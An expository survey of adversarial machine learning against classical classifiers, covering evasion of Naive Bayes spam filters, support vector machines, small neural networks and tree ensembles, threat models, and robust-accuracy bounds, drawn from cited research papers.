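# Adversarial vulnerability of Naive Bayes, support vector machines and tree ensembles

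## How do these classifiers decide, and what counts as an attack?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, or card payments into fraudulent and legitimate ones. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from labelled examples, and its users assume that new inputs will resemble those examples. Adversarial machine learning studies what happens when someone has a reason to violate that assumption. For example, a spammer may reword a message until the filter lets it through, or a rival may flood the filter with doctored mail so that it blocks legitimate senders when retrained.

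Attacks on classifiers were first tested on spam filters, in studies from 2004, and most attention has since gone to deep neural networks for images. The same attacks work on older, simpler classifiers: Naive Bayes, support vector machines, small fully connected networks, and ensembles of decision trees. Many of these are still in use. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes most industrial uses of AI as predictive systems, which label and score things rather than generate text or pictures. That class also includes deep networks, so this is weak evidence about trees in particular. In November 2025 the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reported from a round of workshops that banks mainly use tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection. The sample was 13 banks, according to the ECB's slides, and the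 supervisors warn against generalising from it. The evidence that support vector machines are still used is more anecdotal. An undated NVIDIA blog post describes a mixture of boosted trees, neural networks and support vector models that came second in a rainfall-prediction contest.

### From features to a score

All of these classifiers take a list of numerical features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the presence of certain words or the size of a payment. They compute a score g(x) from the features and compare it with a threshold, usually zero. Here, a positive score means the input is classified as malicious and a negative score means it is classified as legitimate, so the attacker tries to lower the score.

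Naive Bayes adds up evidence in the form of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes:

g(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term is the prior log-odds that a message is spam. Each further term covers one feature and is the log of the ratio between how often that feature value occurs in spam and how often it occurs in legitimate mail. A word twenty times as common in spam adds log 20, about 3.0. A word three times as common in legitimate mail subtracts log 3, about 1.1. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that features occur independently within each class. This is false of nearly all language, but it allows the terms to be added.

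A linear support vector machine also adds up one term per feature: g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. But while Naive Bayes estimates each weight separately by counting, the support vector machine chooses them all together. It places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples, with some allowance for examples on the wrong side.

Where no flat boundary separates the classes well, a kernel support vector machine can draw a curved one. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, give its score as

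g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Here the sum runs over training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, the αᵢ are weights fixed in training, and the kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian, or RBF, kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, the score is a weighted vote among the stored examples, and those near x count most.

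A fully connected network passes the features through layers of units. Every unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before and bends it through a fixed curve. With one hidden layer and the S-shaped sigmoid curve σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the formula is

g(x) = σ( Σₖ wₖ σ( Σⱼ vₖⱼ xⱼ + bₖ ) + b )

This score lies between 0 and 1, so the threshold sits at one half. Deeper networks repeat the inner step.

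For the support vector machines with such kernels and for this network, a small change in a feature produces a small change in the score, and the gradient, or slope, gives the direction and size of that change. Most attacks on such models follow the gradient, which trees do not have.

### Trees and their leaf boxes

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. An input starts at the root, goes left or right at every test, and ends in a leaf, which holds a number or a class. A tree with a single test is a decision stump.

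A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest builds its trees independently on different random samples of the data and averages their predictions (*Gradient Boosting Methods*, Boston University course notes). Gradient boosting builds them one after another, each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. In the version described in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019), the next tree is fitted with each example weighted by exp(−yF(x)), where F(x) is the total of the trees so far and y is the correct label. If the correct label is +1, an example with a total of −1 weighs about seven times as much as one with a total of +1. To classify a new input, boosting adds up the leaf values, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability. For both kinds of ensemble, the decision depends on the sign of a sum of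 leaf values, once the forest's threshold is shifted to zero.

Each test on the way to a leaf narrows the range of one feature. The inputs that reach a leaf therefore form a rectangular region, the leaf box, with one interval per feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compute these boxes by walking down the tree in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*. The root's box is the whole space, and each child inherits its parent's box with one interval cut at the threshold. The leaf boxes of a tree fill the input space without overlapping.

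An invented example with two trees shows what happens when such boxes overlap between trees. The first tree outputs −1 for any card payment of up to 500 euros. Above 500 euros it outputs +2 if the account is at most 30 days old, and −0.5 if it is older. The second tree looks only at the amount, and outputs −0.5 up to 800 euros and +1 above that. Adding the two gives these totals, with a positive total meaning fraud:

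| Payment | Account up to 30 days old | Account over 30 days old |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Over €500, up to €800 | +1.5 | −1 |
| Over €800 | +3 | +0.5 |

Three leaves and two leaves make six pairs, but one pair cannot occur because no payment is both under 500 euros and over 800. Each of the other five corresponds to a region where a box of the first tree intersects a box of the second, and the total is constant within each region. On a new account, payments of 510, 509 and 501 euros all score +1.5, but at 500 euros the score drops to −1.5. The gradient is zero inside each region and undefined on the edges, so an attacker starting at 510 euros cannot use it to find the boundary ten euros away.

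Real ensembles have many such regions. K thresholds on a feature divide its axis into K + 1 intervals, and the interval counts multiply across features, so twenty features with nine thresholds each allow 10²⁰ combinations. Because the number of regions is finite, exact statements about trees are possible in principle, but there are far too many regions to check one by one. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that the search for an evading input is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

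### Attacks on training and attacks on the trained model

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks along three axes. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, which watches network traffic and flags hostile connections.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training data and through it the classifier. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished classifier, by probing it or analysing it offline.
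- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets hostile traffic accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors, false alarms included, that the system becomes useless and its administrators may switch it off.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular intrusion or a few. An indiscriminate attack succeeds with any intrusion at all. Barreno and colleagues treat this axis as a continuous scale.

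The axes can be combined in any way. For example, corrupting the training data so that the system rejects legitimate connections to one company's server is a causative, targeted availability attack.

Later work mostly uses the terms poisoning and evasion. A poisoning attack, the causative case, adds or alters training data so that the resulting classifier makes errors. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. Evasion is narrower than "exploratory", which also covers attempts to extract information about the model or its data. NIST now classifies those attempts as privacy attacks. Training and use can also overlap in practice, because many filters keep learning from the traffic they classify. Barreno and colleagues point out that this online learning may make causative attacks easier, and that gradual ones may be hard to notice.

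Calling a classifier vulnerable or safe requires specifying the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much, and how difficult each change is. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, they can only submit queries and see outputs, which may be numerical scores or only labels. Many cases fall in between. For example, Biggio and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, and attacks the surrogate instead of the target. If the attacker can query the target, its answers are the best labels for the surrogate's training data.

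White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but researchers use them to test the model itself rather than the secrecy around it. Barreno and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is usual in computer security.

The changes an attacker can make depend on the application. In malicious PDF detection, one of Biggio and colleagues' test cases, the attacker cannot feasibly remove content, and adding content can change several features at once. A threat model in which every feature can change freely and independently assumes a stronger attacker than any real one.

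### The evasion problem

Kantchelian and colleagues state the evasion problem in one line. Given an input x, a classifier c and a distance d, find the altered input x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to c(x′) ≠ c(x)

The smallest value of d is the minimal evasion distance of x. The distance represents the attacker's effort. Keeping it small also ensures that x′ is still the same kind of thing as x. If someone redraws a handwritten 2 until it is a 6, a classifier that labels it "6" is correct.

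Most papers measure the size of an attack with one of four distances. L0 counts the features that changed. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. L2 is their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. L∞ is the largest single change. Which attack is smallest can depend on the distance used. Suppose a fraudster wants to pay 820 euros from an account 20 days old, which the two trees above score at +3. Cutting the payment to 500 euros changes one feature and brings the score to −1.5. Cutting it only to 800 euros and waiting eleven days changes two features, each by a smaller amount, and brings the score to −1.

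| Distance | Cut the payment to €500 | Cut it to €800 and wait 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 2 |
| L1 | 320 | 31 |
| L2 | 320 | 22.8 |
| L∞ | 320 | 20 |

The first attack is smaller under L0, and the second is smaller under the other three measures. Adding euros to days is arbitrary. Andriushchenko and Hein rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, which makes the sum possible but not always meaningful. When all features are yes-or-no, such as whether each word in a list is present, L1 equals L0, and L∞ is useless because every change has size 1.

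Biggio and colleagues prefer to fix a budget dₘₐₓ and look for the input within it that has the lowest score, minimising g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ dₘₐₓ. They argue that an input that barely crosses the boundary makes a poor attack, because the defender can stop it by shifting the threshold slightly. Their version suits an attacker, while finding the minimal evasion distance is more useful for measuring the classifier. Another way to measure it is to ask whether any evading input exists within distance ε of x. Chen and colleagues note that anyone who can answer this for every ε can find the minimal evasion distance by binary search.

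### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every change the threat model allows. With a budget of ε, an input counts toward robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly and its minimal evasion distance exceeds ε.

Computing robust accuracy exactly means solving the evasion problem for each test input, which often takes too much computation, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds instead. A successful attack proves that an input is not robust, but a failed one proves nothing, since a better attack might succeed. The share of inputs still classified correctly under an attack is therefore an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change alters the decision on a given input. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified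 is a lower bound, because an input without a certificate may still be robust.

Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test inputs right. An attack breaks 250 of these, and a verification program certifies 550. Robust accuracy then lies between 55% and 70%, and the status of 150 inputs is unknown.

Those 150 matter because either bound can move without any change in the classifier. A weak attack raises the upper bound. In the extreme case, a gradient attack on a random forest finds no evading inputs because the gradient is zero, so the forest's robust accuracy appears to equal its ordinary accuracy. A defence can also make a classifier appear more robust by making evading inputs harder to find without removing them. NIST describes a history of published defences that looked good against weak attackers and failed against stronger ones. An imprecise verification program lowers the lower bound,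 which makes a robust classifier look vulnerable. Comparisons between model families are especially exposed to these errors, because a difference between one family's upper bound and another's lower bound may reflect the tools more than the models.

For tree ensembles, the gap between the two bounds can sometimes be closed. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) builds on exact methods that return one of three results for each input: an evading input within the budget, a proof that none exists, or a time-out. If no run times out, the two bounds meet and robust accuracy is known exactly for that test set, distance and ε. Each time-out on a correctly classified input leaves one more case undecided, and because the problem is NP-complete, no one can promise to avoid time-outs on large ensembles.

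## How can a Naive Bayes spam filter be evaded?

Because Naive Bayes adds up the evidence from each word, a spammer can keep the suspicious words and outweigh them with others. Paul Graham's *So Far, So Good* (2003) identified only two ways to get past such a filter, which were to add more words typical of legitimate mail or to use fewer words typical of spam. Graham, who had helped to popularise Bayesian filtering a year earlier, reported that spammers were trying both without success and that his own filtering rate was still over 99.7%.

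### Which words get a message through

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the filter POPFile that he had presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through, because a recipient's filter is unlikely to associate a random word with legitimate mail. In the second, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with random words and a web bug, a remote image that loads from the sender's server when someone opens the message. He used the web bugs to see which messages had arrived, then trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in those messages. This gave him a small set of words that could get a spam message past the user's filter.

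The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A contributor to the Python mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that the recipient had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) added that a spammer could find such words without sending any mail. He had looked at the uncommon words near his e-mail address online, and around 40% of them were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate mail). This method worked less well than the web bugs.

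Words of this kind help against one person's filter. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2004, Wittel and Wu tried words that everybody uses. They added between 10 and 400 random words to a very short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. One set used words from a dictionary, and another used a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. Of the two filters they tested, CRM114 caught every message. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did worse. With 50 common words added, it marked 984 of the 1,000 messages as unsure and 16 as spam, and with 100 it passed 943 as legitimate. Dictionary words were much less effective. SpamBayes passed no messages as legitimate with 100 of them added, and 858 with 400. Graham-Cumming later wrote in a review that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only if "unsure" counts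 as getting past.

The result also depended on the mail used for training. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2004) objected that the test message had no headers except sender and subject, although headers carry much of the evidence, and that the legitimate mail and spam came from different collections. When Meyer repeated the test with public mail, adding 100 common words got at least 781 of 1,000 messages through, depending on how he trained the filter. When he trained it on his own mail, no message passed as legitimate at any length, though in one run the filter classed 903 of 1,000 as unsure. A spammer sending one set of words to many people therefore does better against a filter shared by a whole organisation than against personal filters.

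### The cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models these tricks as a game between a defender, who builds a classifier, and a spammer, who alters messages. The defender's utility rises with correct verdicts and falls with wrong ones, and measuring a feature may also reduce it. The spammer's utility rises when spam is delivered. Changing feature i from xᵢ to v reduces the spammer's utility by Wᵢ(xᵢ, v), and the reductions for separate changes add up. In this model, legitimate senders do not alter their messages.

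Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but computing it is generally infeasible. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages, and a classifier may label each one either way, so the defender has 2 to the power 2ⁿ classifiers to choose from. Dalvi and colleagues therefore studied a single exchange, in which the defender trains an ordinary Naive Bayes filter, the spammer finds the best response to it, and the defender then finds the best response to the spammer.

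The spammer first needs to know how far a message is above the threshold. Write LO(x) for the log-odds that message x is spam, and LO(xᵢ) for the term that feature i contributes. The threshold depends on what errors cost the defender. If a correct verdict is worth 1, a missed spam message costs 1 and a blocked legitimate message costs 10, the defender should block a message only when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5. The amount by which the log-odds exceed the threshold is

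gap(x) = LO(x) − log 5.5

Changing feature i to v takes ΔLOᵢᵥ = LO(xᵢ) − LO(v) off this gap. Let δᵢᵥ be 1 if the spammer makes that change and 0 otherwise. The cheapest set of changes that gets the message accepted solves an integer program:

minimise Σᵢ Σᵥ Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) δᵢᵥ

subject to Σᵢ Σᵥ ΔLOᵢᵥ δᵢᵥ ≥ gap(x), and Σᵥ δᵢᵥ ≤ 1 for each i

The first condition requires the changes to close the gap, and the second allows each feature only one new value. Dalvi and colleagues call the altered message the minimum-cost camouflage of x. Finding it is the minimal evasion distance problem with the spammer's costs as the distance. If the camouflage costs more than a delivered message is worth, the spammer sends the original unchanged.

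If all words cost the same, the spammer simply adds the strongest ones first. If the cost depends on a word's length, this rule can fail. Suppose a message must lose 2.0 in log-odds, and three words are available:

| Word | Takes off | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| phonology | 1.6 | 9 |
| noun | 1.1 | 4 |
| verb | 1.0 | 4 |

A spammer who starts with the strongest word adds "phonology" and then "noun", using 13 characters. "Noun" and "verb" together lower the score by 2.1 and use only 8. Choosing the words that lower the score most per character works here, but it fails if the score must fall by 2.5. The spammer would then add "noun", "verb" and "phonology", using 17 characters, when "phonology" and "verb" would suffice with 13.

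This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses from items with different weights and values to get the best total within a limit. The 0–1 knapsack problem is NP-hard, and because it reduces to the spammer's problem, that problem is NP-hard too. Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and builds the larger ones from them. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of taking off w units using only the first i features. Then

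F(i, w) = minᵥ [ F(i − 1, w − ΔLOᵢᵥ) + Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) ]

where leaving the feature alone is one of the options and costs nothing. F is 0 when w is zero or less, and infinite when features run out before w does.

With units of 0.1, the message above must lose 20 units. The program considers the words in the order "noun", "verb", "phonology". If it leaves out "phonology", it needs both short words to cover the 20 units, so F(2, 20) = 8. If it uses "phonology", 4 units remain and either short word covers them, so the total is 9 + 4 = 13. The program returns the smaller total, 8. Its running time is proportional to the gap in units times the total number of feature values. Smaller units make the answer more precise but the program slower.

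### A filter that expects the disguise

The defender's best response changes only the probability that Naive Bayes assigns to a message x′ given that it is spam. This becomes the total probability of all the spam messages that the spammer would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the spammer would send it unaltered. The model of legitimate mail stays the same. A message that only just passes the old filter, thanks to a few words strongly associated with legitimate mail, becomes suspicious because it is the easiest disguise for several blocked messages.

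Checking every possible original would take too long. Dalvi and colleagues shortened the search by proving that every change in a minimum-cost disguise is necessary, so undoing any one of them makes the old filter block the message again. They also proved that if x′ is the minimum-cost disguise of a message, it is also the minimum-cost disguise of any version of that message with some of the changes already made. Undoing changes one at a time therefore gives a lower bound on the probability, and this bound worked well enough in their experiments.

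One of the two test collections was Ling-Spam, with 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 to the spammer. Adding a word cost 1, and adding a character in the second scenario cost 0.1. In a third scenario, the spammer could replace words only with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, at a cost of 1 each. The errors below are for a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message.

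| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by adversary-aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked, ordinary / aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported | 2 / not reported |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 | 2 / 0 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 | 2 / 0 |
| Replace up to 20 words | 408 | 164 | 2 / 1 |

With 20 added words, the spammer got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter let 93 through, one fewer than with no attack, and blocked no legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the attack can help the defender. A spammer who can disguise spam well rarely sends it undisguised, so a message that looks like plain spam is more likely to be legitimate.

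Five assumptions lie behind this recovery:

- The spammer and the defender know each other's costs and gains, and the spammer also knows every probability in the filter.
- The spammer believes that the filter is still ordinary Naive Bayes.
- The defender assumes that the spammer always sends the cheapest disguise.
- Nobody has tampered with the training data.
- Changing a feature in two steps never costs less than changing it directly.

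The defence depends mostly on the second and third assumptions, and a spammer can break them by adding a few more characters. Suppose the spammer adds all three words to the message that needed to lose 2.0. The message now lies 1.7 below the threshold, and it stays below if any one of the three is removed. If the original text held no stronger legitimate word, the three-word version is not the disguise that needs the fewest added characters for any spam message. The adversary-aware filter therefore treats it as ordinary Naive Bayes would, and lets it through. The spammer has added 17 characters instead of 8, with a limit of 200. None of the experiments included a spammer who overshoots in this way, although Biggio and colleagues recommend the same strategy when they advise going well past the boundary.

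Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other for many rounds. In each round the spammer trained a new Naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and chose the best words against that model. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain Naive Bayes in every round, but in the word-adding scenario its performance kept alternating between two values. The spammer filled each round's spam with words that looked legitimate, so they no longer looked legitimate in the next. The spammer then dropped them, and once they had disappeared from spam they looked legitimate again and the spammer reused them. Even in this experiment, the spammer modelled the filter as ordinary Naive Bayes. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, also point out that Dalvi and colleagues' adversary does not respond optimally to the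 adversary-aware filter.

### Learning the filter through queries

A real spammer does not have the filter's probabilities. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a black-box attacker who learns only whether the classifier blocks each input. The attacker also starts with one blocked input and one accepted input, and knows which features the classifier uses. The aim is to find an accepted input that is as close as possible to an ideal message xᵃ, such as the most persuasive version of a sales pitch. The cost of an input x is

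a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. With all prices equal to 1, this is the L1 distance. Lowd and Meek asked whether the attacker can get within a fixed factor of the lowest possible cost using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The attacker may do so without reconstructing the whole classifier.

Their main results concern linear classifiers, such as Naive Bayes over word features and linear support vector machines, which block an input if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold.

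If the features are continuous, the attacker can estimate all the relevant weights. The attacker starts from the blocked input and changes its features one by one to match the accepted input until the label flips. The last feature changed has a non-zero weight, which the attacker uses as the unit of measurement. A binary search along that feature finds an accepted input very close to the boundary. The attacker then moves this input one unit further from the boundary along the same feature and tests how far each of the other features must move to cross it. A feature that must move four units has a quarter of the weight. In each test, the attacker increases the step until the label flips and then narrows the interval, so extra precision takes few extra queries.

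If each unit of change to a feature carries a fixed penalty, the attack with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty per unit. Suppose the score must fall by 6, and two features have weights 3 and 2 and penalties of 3 and 1 per unit. Changing the first by two units gives a total penalty of 6, while changing the second by three units gives 3. Any mixture gives a higher total than changing the second feature alone. Because the attacker knows the weights only approximately, the total penalty may exceed the minimum, but it is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any ε above zero that the attacker chooses. With ε = 0.01, it is at most 1% above the minimum.

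This method needs features whose values can change by as much as necessary. A Boolean feature, such as the presence of a word, can change only once, so the attacker may have to change many of them together. It is also difficult to find out whether a Boolean feature matters. Lowd and Meek define a sign witness for a feature as a pair of inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different labels. Such a pair shows whether the feature counts for or against the message. They prove that deciding whether a sign witness exists is NP-complete.

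The proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, suppose a classifier has features with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and a threshold of 12. An input containing the features with weights 3 and 9 scores exactly 12 and passes. Adding the feature with weight 0.5 raises the score to 12.5, and the classifier blocks it. If the threshold is 11, adding that feature never changes the result, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to exactly 11. An efficient method for finding sign witnesses would therefore solve every subset-sum problem efficiently, which no known algorithm can do.

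This result does not protect the filter, since the attacker can find a disguise that needs few changes without knowing what every feature does. Lowd and Meek gave a procedure for Boolean features that are all equally hard to change. The attacker starts with the accepted message and lists its differences from the ideal spam. The attacker then shortens the list one change at a time, either by undoing a change or by replacing two changes with one new one, as long as the filter still accepts the message. When neither step works, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise.

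A small case shows why. Suppose the ideal message must lose 2.0 in log-odds to pass the filter, the current disguise has five changes, and another disguise has only two, both different from those five. Undoing any of the five would get the message blocked, so any four of them take off less than 2.0, and the two weakest together take off less than 1.0. One of the two changes in the other disguise must take off at least 1.0, so it can replace those two weak changes. The procedure would have found this replacement, so it could not have stopped at five. The full proof also covers disguises that share some changes.

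The factor of 2 holds only when all changes have equal cost, so it does not apply to a spammer whose cost depends on the number of characters changed. Li and Vorobeychik list later extensions beyond linear classifiers, including their own. In 2014 they showed that if a classifier can be learned in polynomial time, an attacker can also reverse engineer it in polynomial time, to any precision.

Lowd and Meek tested the Boolean procedure on filters with almost 290,000 features, trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. They set the filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate they attributed partly to labelling errors. The attacker could change 23,000 dictionary words. Against Naive Bayes, the median disguise needed 23 changes, 13.6% more than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more than the minimum. The median attack took 261,000 queries, and the largest took almost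 6.5 million. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail reduced the median to 25,000 queries but raised the median number of changes to 34. These figures exclude the 16.3% of Naive Bayes runs in which the attacker never found a first feature with a non-zero weight. Lowd and Meek allowed changes only to the message body in this search, and expected that a real attacker would succeed by also adjusting the subject line or trying another pair of messages.

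### Good words for many messages

A spammer who sends millions of messages would rather find one list of words that works for most of them. Lowd and Meek looked for such lists in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a separate study that used the same Hotmail data. They measured each list by how many words it would take to get half of all blocked spam through the filter.

When spammers did not query the filter, their success depended heavily on which words they added. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them. The most frequent words in ordinary English helped, but evading Naive Bayes took between 898 and 1,920 of them, depending on the source. Only 112 words were needed when they were chosen for being frequent in Reuters news articles and rare in spam. This selection method resembles how Naive Bayes computes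 its weights, so a spammer with public text and a collection of spam can approximate the filter without querying it.

A spammer who can query the filter can test words individually. The simpler attack starts with a message that is only just blocked and adds one dictionary word at a time. If the filter accepts the message, the spammer records that word as good. A stronger attack also ranks the words by adding a good word and a spammy word to the same message and using the verdict to tell which weighs more. Lowd and Meek tried both attacks on Naive Bayes and on a maximum entropy filter, another linear classifier, whose weights are learned together to separate the two classes.

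| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No queries, best list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Without an attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than Naive Bayes, but an attack needed only nine words to evade it. The filter relied on a few features with very large weights. The feature that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied 63% of the weight needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% in Naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek retrained the filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than Naive Bayes.

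Whether 62,000 queries are too many depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach ten million people, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham-Cumming recommended cutting off all feedback to spammers, for example by blocking remote images and delivery-failure reports. This does little to protect a shared filter if the spammer can open an account that uses it and check the inbox. Adding random errors to the filter's answers would not help much either, because the spammer could repeat each query and average the results.

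Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective defence. They disguised spam by adding up to 100 words per message from lists of 1,000 good words. With the best lists, 87% of the spam that Naive Bayes had blocked got through. After retraining on 5,000 messages, including the disguised spam, the filter blocked a slightly higher share of disguised spam than it had originally blocked of unaltered spam. But the spammer in this test did not query the retrained filter for a new list, and Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Li and Vorobeychik consider repeated retraining a weak answer because evasion is quick while labelling new messages is slow and expensive. Retraining also exposes the filter to poisoning. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

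## How are support vector machines and fully connected networks attacked with gradients?

An attacker who knows the gradient of a classifier's score can change all the features at once, in the proportions that lower the score fastest, instead of testing them one at a time. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the minimal evasion distance can be calculated exactly.

### The distance to a flat boundary

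Write a linear score as g(x) = w·x + b, where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and take an input with a positive score. A change δ adds w·δ to the score, so the attacker needs w·δ to equal −g(x). How large δ must be depends on the distance used to measure it. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. A change of size r therefore lowers the score by at most r‖w‖*, and a change in the best direction lowers it by exactly that much. The minimal evasion distance is

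|g(x)| / ‖w‖*

Under L2, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector w. Under L∞, the attacker can move every feature by the full amount, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under L1, the attacker does best to put the whole perturbation into one feature, so the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8.

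| Distance | Dual norm of w | Minimal evasion distance | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) |
| L1 | 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (3, −1) |

All three points score zero, so the attacker must move slightly further to cross the decision boundary. Lowd and Meek found the same L1 attack for continuous features when changes to every feature count equally.

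The formula assumes that features can take any value. In this example the second feature always ends up negative, which is impossible if it is a count. If neither feature can fall below zero, the closest point on the boundary is (1.67, 0) under all three distances, and the minimal evasion distances rise to 1.67 for L2, 1.33 for L∞ and 2.33 for L1. Limits on the features can never shorten the evasion distance, so the formula still gives a valid lower bound.

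### Following a curved score downhill

Kernel machines and networks have curved boundaries, and no such formula exists for them. Biggio and colleagues attack them by gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. For a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, the gradient is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ)

Most training examples drop out of this sum because αᵢ is non-zero only for examples on or inside the margin (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*). A step against the gradient moves x away from nearby malicious examples with non-zero αᵢ and towards nearby legitimate ones.

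For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives

∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) Σₖ wₖ sₖ(1 − sₖ) vₖᵢ

where sₖ is the output of hidden unit k, and wₖ and vₖᵢ are the network's weights. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start at the malicious input x⁰, with a fixed step length and a budget dₘₐₓ.
2. Calculate the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Take one step in the opposite direction.
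4. If the new point is further than dₘₐₓ from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
5. Repeat until a step hardly lowers the score.

If the features are whole numbers, the attacker moves to the neighbouring point whose direction best matches the one the gradient calls for.

Descent can end in the wrong place. Take an invented classifier with one feature, a malicious training example at 0 and a legitimate one at 4:

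g(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 4)²) + 0.1

Suppose γ = 1 and the attacker starts at x = −1, where the score is 0.47. The malicious example is to the right, so gradient descent moves left, and the score falls towards 0.1 without ever becoming negative. The inputs that evade this classifier lie between about 2.49 and 5.52. To reach them, the attacker would first have to cross the peak near 0, where the score is 1.1.

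Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate examples. The attack now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples that the attacker has collected. The bandwidth h sets how far the pull of each example reaches, and λ sets how strong it is. The sum is an estimate of how densely legitimate data fill the region around x. In the invented case, with k((x − xᵢ)/h) = exp(−|x − xᵢ|/h), λ = 20 and h = 10, the pull towards 4 is stronger than the slope of g along the whole route, and the attack succeeds.

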